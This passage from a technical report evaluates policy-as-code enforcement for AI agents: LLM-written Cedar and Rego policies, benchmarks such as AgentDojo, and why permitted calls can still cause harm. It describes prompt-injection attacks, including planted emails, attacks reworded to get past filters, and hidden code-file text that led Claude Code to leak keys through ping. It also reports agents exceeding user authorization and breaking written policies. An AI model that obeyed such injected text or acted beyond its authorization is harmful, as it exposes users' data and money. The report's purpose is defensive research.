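| Schema validation | Invented tools, misspelled arguments, mismatched types | An amount in dollars where the tool expects cents |
| Policy analysis, for ordinary Cedar conditions | Rules that never apply, allow everything or cancel each other | A wrong limit or a missing condition |
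| Human review | Any of these, if the reviewer notices | A misreading that the reviewer shares |

AWS acknowledges that validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant" and leaves that judgment to the document's owner.

### Policies that pass their own tests

Four studies from 2026 measured how well models write policies, and each defined a correct policy differently. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* counts a Rego policy as correct if it compiles, satisfies a linter, and passes two tests, one with a permitted request and one with a forbidden request.

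The study used 372 access rules in English. The baseline was a single prompt that asked a model to translate a rule into Rego. The proposed system has the model extract the parts of each rule, such as the subject, action and conditions, then checks them against a list of the organization's terms and generates code from them. It produced correct policies for 50.3% of the rules, compared with 15.3% for the single prompt.

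Some of the baseline's failures are dangerous because the code compiles. Given a rule that contractors may not delete records, a model may write only this:

```
default allow := false
```

On its own, this line denies everything. But it contains no specific prohibition, so if another rule lets all staff delete records, contractors can delete them too. The single prompt handled 37.5% of prohibitions correctly, and the system handled 87.5%. For rules that depend on who owns a record, the figures were 40% and 100%. The study also reports that its safeguards reduced such failures to zero, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.5% of prohibitions the system still got wrong.

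Passing tests is weak evidence here, because the system generates both the policy and the tests, and can repair tests that fail. Suppose the system interprets "the assigned nurse may view the chart" as "any nurse may view the chart". A test that checks that a nurse can open the chart and a receptionist can't would pass, even though the policy lets every nurse open every patient's chart. The study distinguishes its measure from full agreement with the original intent.

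### Policies that match a reference

In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) checked generated policies with Cedar's solver instead of tests. For each requirement, reference policies set upper and lower bounds on access, and a generated policy counted as correct only if it met every bound. Some checks also required the policy to allow at least one request of a certain kind.

One requirement says that finance managers may pay invoices only in business hours. Each invoice also needs approval, except when the manager is on the corporate network. In abbreviated Cedar, a tempting translation and the intended one are:

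```
tempting:  permit ... when { businessHours && approved };
           permit ... when { corporateNetwork };

intended:  permit ... when { businessHours &&
                             (approved || corporateNetwork) };
```

The tempting version is valid Cedar, but it lets managers on the corporate network make payments at midnight.

Zhou and colleagues tested models on 375 requirements. They also trained two smaller open models, first on verified examples and then with a method called RAISE-OC. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes several policies for a requirement and learns from the difference between successes and failures. It learns nothing if every attempt fails, which happened for about a third of the requirements. In those cases, RAISE-OC shows the model a failed check, with a counterexample if the solver has one, and the model tries again. Training then makes the model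 more likely to write the successful policies even without that feedback.

| Model | Valid Cedar | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 45.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on examples | 99.2% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with RAISE-OC | 99.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 79.7% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on examples | 99.7% | 46.4% |
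| Qwen3.8-27B, with RAISE-OC | 99.7% | 48.0% |

For a company that relies on validation, the most important result is that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 almost always wrote valid Cedar, but two thirds of their policies were still wrong. Their policies passed over 70% of the individual checks on average, so many of the wrong ones were partly right. Most of the smaller models' improvement came from the examples. With RAISE-OC, the 9B model solved only 15 more requirements and the 27B model only six more, in one training run each.

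The trained models had an advantage because their training and test requirements came from the same 44 templates. They could learn how this data set usually expresses an exception, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 had to infer it. Zhou and colleagues report that the training also helped on a separately built benchmark, so the improvement isn't limited to these templates.

A reference policy is correct only if its author read the requirement correctly. An employee could reasonably think that the network exception lifts both limits on payments, and the tempting translation would then be right. Because the reference encodes only one reading, a model's translation fails if it follows the other.

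Zhou and colleagues could settle such questions because they started with a structured specification and had GPT-5.5 turn it into English, so the intended meaning was formal from the beginning. Most companies work in the opposite direction, as the retailer does when it starts with a sentence in a handbook. If the developer who misread that sentence also writes the reference, the lower bound will require every refund from $1 to $500 to go through. The per-call cap will then pass, and a policy that correctly enforces finance's monthly limit will fail because it denies a second refund of $450.

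### Policies judged by what they block

Another approach is to run a policy on an agent's recorded calls and count how many it stops. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) did this in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* with agents that work on medical records. Their system generates a Cedar schema from the agent's tools, then a model drafts policies that two critics check. The strict critic uses Cedar's software to find syntax errors, schema mismatches, rules that never apply and conflicts. The soft critic uses two language model steps to check whether the policies match the original text.

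Hong and colleagues wrote a synthetic hospital policy with 88 rules and coded 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues used that work as a baseline. They generated Cedar from the policy's text for more of the 88 rules and added rules that a model transcribed from Hong and colleagues' code. With the 23 handwritten rules enforced, the agents' runs violated none of them, but the Cedar policies would still have blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs and 42 of 49 adversarial ones.

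These figures show that the Cedar policies cover more, but not that the blocks were right. Among ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record, the policies blocked all 89 in one setup, 79 of 84 in another and 85 of 86 in a third. Mondl and colleagues present this as a strong result, yet a policy that denies every change would score 100%. Two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before a change. The recorded agents had presumably never been told to do either, so an agent that knew the rules might be blocked less often. Mondl and colleagues say they measured coverage rather than usefulness, and warn that developers may switch off policies that block too much.

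### Policies judged by what the agent does next

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) ran agents with the generated rules in force. Its compiler uses a language model only to match each clause of a written policy with tools and with a condition from a fixed list that people program in advance. The list has 34 conditions for three customer-service domains. The model does the matching five times, and the compiler keeps the matches that appear in a majority of attempts.

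Ordinary code then checks the candidate rules against the tools' schemas. In the retail domain, the model turned "authenticate the user" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform the login, until the user had logged in. The compiler removed those two tools from the rule. In the airline domain, the model required the user's confirmation for tools that only look things up. Defects like these affected 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the retail candidates. After also removing duplicates and unstable matches, the compiler kept 10 of 79 airline candidates and 5 of 53 retail candidates.

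While the agent works, the gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If a planted note leads the agent to claim that the user has approved a transfer, the claim doesn't affect the decision. Each confirmation works only once, so the agent has to ask again before retrying a failed change.

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service under written policies, and on AgentDojo, which plants malicious instructions in an agent's data. The agent used the open model gemma-4-26B except where the table names another:

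| Measure | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Airline changes that broke the policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) |
| Retail changes that broke the policy | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| Airline changes that broke the policy, Llama-3.3-70B | 359 of 413 (86.9%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo banking | 46.5% | 0% |
| Banking tasks completed under attack | 64.9% | 67.4% |
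| Banking tasks completed without an attack | 79.2% | 70.8% |

In the first airline test, the number of changes that followed the policy fell only from 119 to 113, so the gate mostly removed violations. The agent also completed tasks more consistently. The model-compiled rules did not perform significantly worse than 16 handwritten ones, but the test was too small to show that the two sets are equally good.

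Yu and colleagues also ran Progent, in which a model writes a new policy for each user request. On the same banking tasks, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks when there was no attack. Most of the successful attacks involved requests such as paying a bill "like last month". Such a request doesn't name an account, so a policy based on it can't restrict where the money goes. NOMOS's rule comes from the bank's written policy, which allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. That rule also blocks payment of a legitimate bill if the account number appears only in the bill itself.

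A repair for AgentDojo's Slack tasks interfered much more with ordinary work. A rule against unknown recipients tested an argument that the tool didn't have, so it never blocked anything. The compiler replaced its condition with a broader one that blocks any target the user hasn't named. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none, but the agent completed only 14.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 57.1%. Both rules were well formed, but neither did what its clause required.

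Measuring an agent's behavior still depends on how the policy is interpreted, because someone has to encode which calls count as violations. The airline's policy requires the user to confirm changes. The unprotected agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes if each change needs its own confirmation, but in 36.8% if one confirmation can cover a batch.

The four measures would each accept a different kind of wrong policy:

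| Study | What counts as success | A wrong policy that could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| *Structured Decomposition* | Compiling, linting and passing two tests | One whose tests share its misreading |
| Zhou and colleagues | Meeting the bounds set by reference policies | One that repeats an error in the reference |
| Mondl and colleagues | Blocking more recorded runs | One that denies every change |
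| Yu and colleagues | Fewer violations, with tasks still completed | One that shares the scorer's reading of an ambiguous clause |

The percentages therefore can't be used to rank the four systems. Yu and colleagues' measure is the most informative for the retailer because it detects rules that are too strict as well as those that are too loose.

### Checking a policy with its authors

A simple remedy is to show reviewers where each rule came from. NOMOS stores every rule with the exact clause it came from and includes that clause in the error message when the gate blocks a call. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announces a similar feature for Automated Reasoning checks. That service compares a model's answers, rather than its tool calls, with a company's rules.

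Source references help a reviewer notice a missing condition, but they help less with ambiguity. A reviewer who sees "Limit customers' refunds to $500" next to `refundAmount <= 500` may well approve it. In one of Yu and colleagues' own examples, a rule compiled from "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" passed every structural check with its clause attached, but they later found that it blocked more than the clause does.

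A team can also try a policy in log-only mode before enforcing it, and AWS offers this mode for temporal policies too. The best evidence for such trials comes from NOMOS, which replays new rules over recordings of an unprotected agent. In a telecom test, the written policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model instead wrote a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue. In the replay, this rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs where the agent had succeeded. Applied to another tool, the same condition refused none of 44 calls, so the team could keep that part of the rule.

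Trials are better at exposing rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose, because a rule that blocks normal work fills the log with denials. The retailer's per-call cap would allow the $450 refunds on Monday and Tuesday, and the log would look normal unless somebody added up each customer's refunds. Thresholds can also hide problems. Yu and colleagues flag a rule only if it refuses at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs, so they did not flag one that refused five of six.

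Replays of recorded agent runs become less accurate after the first denial, because a live agent would change its plan in response. Ordinary traffic may contain no attacks, so a trial that turns up no problems is weak evidence of how the policy would handle an attack.

AWS's Greenlight also checks proposed rules against recorded calls. According to Pogorelec, its language model can draft rules from procedures, security standards and logs of tool calls, and later propose updates based on the agent's recent activity. People have to approve the updates, and they should be especially careful with rules drawn from logs. If the agent has been overpaying customers for months, the logs will make overpayment look normal.

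People who know what a rule is meant to do can write tests that show it is too loose. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a process that starts with tests a customer has written in plain language and then improves the policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* presents this as a way to turn failing policies into passing ones. The retailer's finance team could write a test that expects a denial when a customer who received $450 on Monday asks for another $450 on Tuesday. The per-call cap fails this test because it allows the second request.

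A solver can help to find such cases by comparing two drafts. Suppose the retailer's own gateway supplies each customer's refunds for the month, and the team writes both readings of the handbook as conditions:

```
per call:      context.input.refundAmount <= 500
per customer:  context.input.refundAmount <= 500 - principal.refundedThisMonth
```

The solver can search for a request that the first draft allows and the second denies, such as a $100 refund for a customer who has already received $450. The team can then ask finance whether to allow that refund, and finance can answer without reading Cedar.

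There is some evidence that counterexamples help models. When Zhou and colleagues showed their trained model which checks its policies had failed, along with the solver's counterexamples, it repaired many of the policies. But those counterexamples came from reference policies that the study defined as correct. It is a separate question whether counterexamples help people notice that a policy they wrote doesn't match their intention, and the four studies concentrate on models and agents.

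Comparing drafts also works only if somebody thinks of the second reading. A company could have two people translate the handbook independently, or have a model translate it several times. *A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification* describes how Automated Reasoning checks translate a statement repeatedly when formalizing it. If the translations differ in meaning, the solver can find a request that one allows and another denies. But if every translator reads the $500 as a limit on each refund, the drafts will agree and nobody will ask finance whether that reading is right.

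## How much policy enforcement protects agents in experiments

Even a policy that exactly matches what its writers intended can make little difference if the agent would have followed it anyway. It can also block so much work that the company switches it off. Experiments can measure both effects by giving agents the same tasks with and without enforcement.

### A test on business records

Millstone and colleagues tested their own system, which uses Cedar to decide on each call and can also edit requests and responses. They gave agents 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira, which tracks software issues, and ServiceNow, which manages requests to IT departments. Some tasks are variants of others, so the 71 form only 35 clusters, each built around one scenario. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini. Each task was run three times under each of 17 combinations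 of a model and a set of safeguards, for a total of 3,621 trials.

In the main comparison, every agent's prompt contained six rules about handling data, and half of the trials added enforcement. A trial counted as a trace failure if the logs showed any of three events: protected data reached the model, the final answer contained an exact protected value, or a forbidden change took effect in the backend. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent had fulfilled the request. A trial counted as safe and useful only if the request was fulfilled, the work was permitted, the agent made the expected tool calls, there was no trace failure, and the judge noticed no disclosure.

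| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Request fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The rules in the prompt led agents to reveal less in their answers but had little effect on what reached the model. Agents couldn't have prevented many of these failures. For example, an agent that opens an issue can't stop Jira from returning a password in the description, but the test counts that as a failure. The 57.6% therefore overstates how often agents broke rules they could have followed.

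The 0.2% also needs careful interpretation because Millstone and colleagues prepared the policies along with the tasks, so the policies covered the same data that the test treated as protected. The software enforced those policies reliably, but a company that forgot to protect a field would get a worse result.

In 20 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 played an attacker and rephrased its requests after each reply, for up to 15 turns. It caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs with the prompt rules alone and in 2 of 227 with enforcement. The attacker didn't know the policies and didn't probe the enforcement software for bugs.

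### Weighted results and unfinished tasks

The simple difference between 57.6% and 0.2% is 57.4 percentage points, but the analysis that Millstone and colleagues planned in advance gives a reduction of 41.2 points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). That analysis compares the same tasks with and without enforcement and gives each cluster of tasks equal weight, regardless of size.

The weighted figure is the better guide, because twelve versions of one scenario provide much less evidence than twelve different scenarios. Suppose a test has one scenario with twelve variants and another with a single task. If enforcement prevents a failure in all twelve variants and makes no difference to the other task, it helps in 92% of the tasks but only half of the scenarios. In the real test, the largest cluster had 12 tasks, while 23 clusters had one. Enforcement reduced failures in 23 of the 34 clusters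 with usable data and made no difference in the other 11.

In the same analysis, safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points (9.5 to 35.2). With GPT-5 as the judge, it rose by 19.1.

The fall in fulfilled requests, from 79.1% to 60.9%, doesn't measure wrongful denials. In 12 of the 71 tasks, the policy was supposed to deny or hold the call, but the judge still counted the forbidden request as work to complete. With enforcement, the agents fulfilled none of these requests. The 12 tasks make up 17% of the test, so they could account for most of the 18-point fall. Five other tasks consisted of work that the policy should leave alone, and the agents fulfilled 90% of those, but five tasks are too few to estimate how often enforcement would obstruct a company's ordinary work.

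The simulated backend mishandled joined filters, but this made little difference to the result. Without the 116 affected trials, the reduction in trace failures is 40.5 points instead of 41.2. Some other trials never finished, and if every missing outcome had gone against enforcement, the estimate would be 33.8. The result is fairly robust for these tasks. Live systems are messier than the simulations, which left out formatted text and didn't test for leaks between separate customers' data.

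### What allow-or-deny decisions leave exposed

In a further experiment, Millstone and colleagues added the safeguards to Sonnet 4.6 in steps. The first step contained only record-level controls, which can deny or hold a call, narrow a query, or drop whole records from a response. The later steps edit the contents of records:

| Safeguards, each added to those above | No trace failure | Request fulfilled | Safe and useful |
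|---|---|---|---|
| Record-level controls | 46.7% | 75.1% | 21.8% |
| Removing fields from responses | 69.4% | 70.0% | 37.6% |
| Masking fields and limiting what agents can write | 88.6% | 65.7% | 51.9% |
| Masking secrets inside remaining text | 100.0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |

With only the rules in its prompt, Sonnet avoided a trace failure in 38.1% of trials, so the record-level controls raised that rate by less than nine percentage points.

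Suppose an agent has to summarize a support ticket into which a customer has pasted a password. Allowing the read exposes the password to the model, while denying it prevents the summary. The right outcome is to return the ticket without the password, which an engine that can only allow or deny can't do. A plain Cedar gateway can do even less than the first step of this experiment, because it can't narrow a query or drop records. A team could prove exactly which calls its policies permit and still be exposed to most of the failures in this test.

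The proportions depend on the choice of tasks, many of which involve sensitive text inside permitted records. For a refund, the call itself causes the harm, so denying the call is enough to prevent it. The 100% figure also depends on whether the secrets in the test match the patterns the system searches for.

Another comparison used a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of enforcement. It reviewed each of the agent's messages and could replace it. Trace failures occurred in 58.6% of trials with the reviewer, compared with none under full enforcement. The reviewer could withhold an answer only after the agent had read the data or changed the record. Reviewing also took 930 extra model calls, and the reviewer sometimes rejected useful answers.

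A model that checks proposed calls can prevent violations before the calls run, but it misses some. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had the policy in its prompt and still violated it in 14.8% of threatening episodes in one test set and 13.2% in a second. Adding a guard model trained to check calls reduced these rates to 8.2% and 7.9%.

### Progent and AgentDojo

Many other evaluations use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel service and bank. Each attack pairs a user's task with a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent reads. Researchers measure how many attacks succeed and how many user tasks the agent completes.

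Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a policy for each request and revise it as the agent works. Suppose a user asks an agent to do everything on a list that Alice emailed:

1. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The list includes posting a summary to Slack, so the model proposes to allow the Slack tool. An SMT solver finds that the new policy permits more calls than the old one, and the change needs approval.
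3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model proposes to allow messages only to that name. The solver finds that the new policy permits nothing extra, so the change takes effect automatically.
4. A planted email asks the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model falls for it and proposes to allow outgoing email, that change needs approval too.

The solver's comparison is the same kind of subset check that Cedar's tools perform. It guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval.

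With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, 39.9% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. Shi and colleagues approved every policy expansion automatically in these runs, to represent a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing. The protection came from the generated policies and, on AgentDojo, a general rule that allowed harmless read-only tools. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. That reviewer was alert enough to reject a malicious address, but had to decide on only 6% of the updates. On ASB, handwritten rules also brought the rate to zero.

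Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that only steer the agent toward a different hotel. They also corrected the scores for another attack by hand, because AgentDojo counts the attempted call as a success even when a policy blocks it. Both choices seem reasonable, but they make comparisons with other studies less exact.

They report little loss of ordinary work, but other researchers who ran Progent found larger losses, as Yu and colleagues did on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, also used AgentDyn, a successor to AgentDojo with more open-ended tasks. The table gives their rates without and with Progent:

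| Test | Agent model | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of AgentDojo | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.1% → 0.8% | 87.8% → 81.6% |
| Half of AgentDojo | MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.1% → 0.2% | 85.7% → 51.0% |
| Half of AgentDyn | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.6% → 1.4% | 76.7% → 21.7% |

Both teams were promoting rival systems and may not have configured Progent as well as its developers would. Still, both confirm that it stops most attacks, though with drawbacks. AgentDyn is particularly hard for a policy based on the user's request, because its legitimate tasks often require the agent to follow instructions it finds while working.

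### How the source of a policy affects its cost

The choice of policy can affect how many tasks an agent completes more than the choice of engine does. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) ran two general policies designed by researchers on the same engine and the same AgentDojo tasks. One tracks how sensitive and trustworthy each piece of data is, and the other tracks where data came from. Attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs without enforcement, and in 0.6% and 0.9% with the two policies. But the GPT-4o agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks with the first policy and 62.5% with the second.

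Zhang and colleagues' own system, ActGov, fits its policies to the benchmark. GPT-5.5 proposed rules over ten rounds, working from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and attacks that had succeeded. A solver checked each version against fixed safety requirements, and people reviewed the rules. Zhang and colleagues used half of each benchmark's attack cases to develop the policies and the other half to test them. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against any of four agent models, and the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. On AgentDyn, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded, and task completion fell by 0 to 17 points.

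The policies didn't transfer well between benchmarks. With policies fitted to AgentDojo, a DeepSeek agent completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, compared with 60.0% under policies fitted to AgentDyn. When policies fitted to AgentDyn were used on AgentDojo, completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. No attack succeeded in either case, but this is weak evidence of protection because the agent completed so few tasks.

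Even the results within AgentDyn may overstate how well the system works. The completion rates are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests the test included all 60 of AgentDyn's user tasks. If so, the fitting probably used many of the same tasks with different attacks. A retailer that tunes its policies on last month's conversations should therefore test them on later ones, and expect to revise them whenever it adds tools.

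### When the model already resists the attack

Newer models often resist AgentDojo's standard attacks without a policy, so a policy has little left to prevent. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a handwritten list of approved payees on 20 attacks from the banking tasks. Even without the list, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3 Flash. The list also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, and the test had so few tasks that this alone lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%.

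However, a defense that stops the standard attacks may not stop better ones. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each attack over six rounds, using only feedback on whether earlier versions had succeeded. Against a GPT-4o-mini agent with no defense, the rewritten attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases. PIGuard, a filter that searches incoming text for malicious instructions, had stopped every standard attack on this agent but let 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeed. Progent's generated policies let 7.7% succeed and lowered the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by at most seven percentage points. Rewording an instruction can hide it from a filter, but it doesn't get a payment to a forbidden account past a policy that checks the payment itself.

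To test enforcement without the model's own resistance to attacks, researchers can also assume that an attacker already controls the agent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted AgentDojo's malicious calls directly into the agent's run. Eighteen attacks succeeded despite enforcement, four of them because the policy was incomplete.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, went further and looked for any sequence of calls that a policy allows and that achieves the attacker's goal. In their system, a language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, and nobody edits it. The policy can depend on the results of earlier calls. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", it can require the agent to list the transactions first, then pay only a sender and an amount on that list.

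Some attacks were impossible because the policy banned a tool they needed. For the rest, Tiffany and colleagues replayed known attacks and had a model search for new ones, then judged the unresolved cases by hand. This is a demanding test, though less conclusive than a solver's proof. They compared the policies with simple lists of allowed tools, also generated for each task:

| Test | Attacks | Ruled out by a tool list | Ruled out by Sapien |
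|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 for each model | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks and over 600 tools. It came with no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote some that misuse the tools each task needs. Many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, which probably explains why a simple list of allowed tools does so well there. A high score on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that enforcement will protect an agent whose normal job includes the dangerous tool, such as one that issues refunds.

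Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with Sapien. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks, depending on the model. On a sample of 20 Toolathlon tasks, agents using four models, including Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 of 80 without a policy.

### The time that enforcement adds

Evaluating a rule takes almost no time compared with a call to a language model, which took 1 to 12 seconds in Kodathala's tests. Loading the policy and writing a durable, tamper-evident log take longer than evaluating the rule. *CATP* (2026) measured about 85 milliseconds per call, including these steps, for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex.

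| Work | Added time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating fixed rules | At most 0.03 ms per call | Kodathala |
| Checking a call against a generated policy | Under 1 ms per call | Tiffany and colleagues |
| Intercepting and logging a call | 15–45 ms per call | Tiffany and colleagues |
| Loading and evaluating a policy, with a durable log | About 85 ms per call | *CATP* |
| Another attempt by the agent after a denial | 4–11 seconds | Tiffany and colleagues |
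| Writing a policy for one task | 43–148 seconds | Tiffany and colleagues |

Using a language model to check each call is also slow. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system that does this for every change an agent makes, their simulations took 74% longer. Millstone and colleagues' system makes no extra model calls, but they didn't measure how much delay it adds.

An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two thirds of the total time. A customer waiting for a refund would notice such a delay, but the retailer can avoid it by writing its policies in advance.

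## Why a permitted call can still do harm

A customer buys a $40 coffee grinder from the retailer, receives it in working order, and tells the agent that it arrived broken. The agent calls ProcessRefund. The customer did buy the grinder, the amount matches the price, and the order wasn't a final sale. The policies allow the call, and the retailer loses $40 to fraud.

The engine decided correctly, and every fact in the request was true. What failed was the managers' inference from a proof about the policies to the safety of the agent. Let C be a condition on a request's attributes and H a harm. The inference is then:

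```
Policy premise:  every request the policies allow satisfies C
Facts premise:   the attributes in the request are true of the call
Harm premise:    no call that satisfies C causes H
Conclusion:      no call the policies allow causes H
```

The conclusion follows from the premises, but policy analysis proves only the policy premise. Whether the facts premise is true depends on who supplies the attributes. The harm premise concerns customers, money and the law, and a solver can't test it because nothing in the schema represents a loss or an injury.

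The plausibility of the harm premise depends on how H is defined. Suppose C is `refundAmount < 500`. The premise is true by definition if H is "a single refund of $500 or more", but, as the coffee grinder case shows, it is false if H is "the retailer pays someone it owes nothing".

The team could try to put the harm into the schema:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource) when { context.harmful };
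```

The solver can now prove that the policies never allow a call whose `harmful` attribute is true, which makes the harm premise trivial. The difficulty is now entirely in the facts premise, because somebody has to set the attribute correctly before each call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues that what counts as "sensitive" or "harmful" depends on context and can't be expressed in formal policy languages. A Cedar policy can check the `harmful` attribute, as this one does, but it can't determine whether a call is harmful.

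*Before the Tool Call* (2026) is more optimistic, describing the gap between what agents can do and what they should do as "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem". That is right for spending limits and for access to other people's accounts, where a company can write down what the agent should do as a condition on the call. But an authorized call can still do harm, as the grinder refund did, and an unauthorized call can be harmless. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The study included 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorized action directly harmed safety or privacy. The reported rates ranged from 16.1% to 21.4% with such harm and from 16.8% to 25.3% without it.

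### Calls that satisfy every condition

A policy can use an added attribute to separate harmful calls from harmless ones, but only if someone can supply the attribute's value before the call runs.

The missing attribute in the grinder case is whether the grinder is really broken. An honest customer with a broken grinder would produce the same request as a dishonest customer, with the same facts in the entity store. A policy's decision depends only on those inputs, so no policy can refund the honest customer and refuse the dishonest one. The policy could require the warehouse to inspect the grinder before any refund, but honest customers would then wait a week for their money. Suppose that 3% of such claims are false, and that return shipping and inspection cost $9 per item. Fraud then costs the retailer an average of $1.20 per refund, which is less than the cost of checking. The retailer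 could instead use the customer's refund history, which is available immediately, but a long history of refunds is only weak evidence that this claim is false.

An email to an approved address can still do harm through its text. Suppose the agent is allowed to email the delivery company's complaints address, and it writes that a named driver stole a customer's parcel. Whether the email defames the driver depends on whether the driver stole the parcel, which can't be determined from the text. A lawyer could estimate the risk before the email is sent, but a court might take years to decide. The retailer can avoid the problem by replacing the free text with a fixed letter into which the tool inserts only an order number and a tracking number, but then the agent can't explain that the parcel was left with a neighbor who has since moved.

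Databases and shells concentrate the same problem in a single argument. In AWS's gateway, AWS maps a JSON string to a Cedar String whatever the string contains, so a whole database command reaches the policy as one piece of text. The team might try to permit only reads:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"RunQuery", resource)
when { context.input.sql like "SELECT *" };
```

In a `like` pattern, the asterisk matches any text, so the solver can prove that every permitted command starts with `SELECT`. But some databases let a `SELECT` statement call a function that changes data, and `SELECT cancel_all_orders()` matches the pattern.

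A better attribute exists here because a parser can read the command before it runs. The documentation of hoop.dev, an access gateway for databases and servers, describes a parser that passes a statement's effects to a Rego policy, so that a deletion nested inside a larger query still counts as a deletion. The commands `CALL` and `EXECUTE` run code that isn't in the statement, so the parser returns "unknown" for them. A cautious policy denies unknown commands, which also blocks some legitimate ones.

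Shell commands are worse, since even a harmless-looking program can send data out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the coding agent Claude Code, which asked for human approval before many commands but let `ping` run without it. Text hidden in a code file instructed the agent to read secret keys and then ping a domain name that contained them. To look up that name, the computer sent it, keys included, to a server the attacker controlled. A rule that allowed `ping` by name would have let this attack through even if it was enforced correctly. A rule about destinations could have stopped it, and a network proxy could have supplied the destination in time for the check.

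A permitted call can lead to harm through what the agent later does with the data. Suppose the agent may read order histories to resolve complaints, and an employee asks it to list customers who seem to be pregnant so that the retailer can send them advertisements. Each read is identical to one that resolves a complaint. The application could add a `purpose` attribute, taken from the support ticket that started the task, but this would describe the task, and the harm depends on what the model later does with the text it has read. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) makes this point with an agent that needs a secret key to deploy software. Access control approves the read because the agent has a legitimate reason to read the key, but a decision about the read can't ensure that the key then goes only to the deployment service.

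Millstone and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb about the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. An agent with all three can leak secrets while carrying out its task, so a policy should remove or restrict at least one.

Finally, denying a call can also do harm, so denying by default is safe only when inaction does no harm. Suppose the agent may email only the customer who is signed in. The manufacturer announces that a coffee machine can catch fire, the agent tries to warn the 300 people who bought one, and the engine denies every call. All three premises can still be true, and the conclusion is true too, because it concerns only calls that the policies allow. This gap is easy to close once someone has thought of it. The retailer's product database can supply a `recalled` attribute before the call, and one more `permit`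 can use it to allow the warnings.

A denial in the middle of a task can also leave things worse than before, for example if the agent cancels an order and the engine then blocks the replacement. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) therefore records false denials, recovery after a block, and leftover changes separately from harmful actions. But its measure of useful work counts an agent that stops calling tools as continuing safely, so it can't show whether the user got what they needed.

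### What permitted answers reveal

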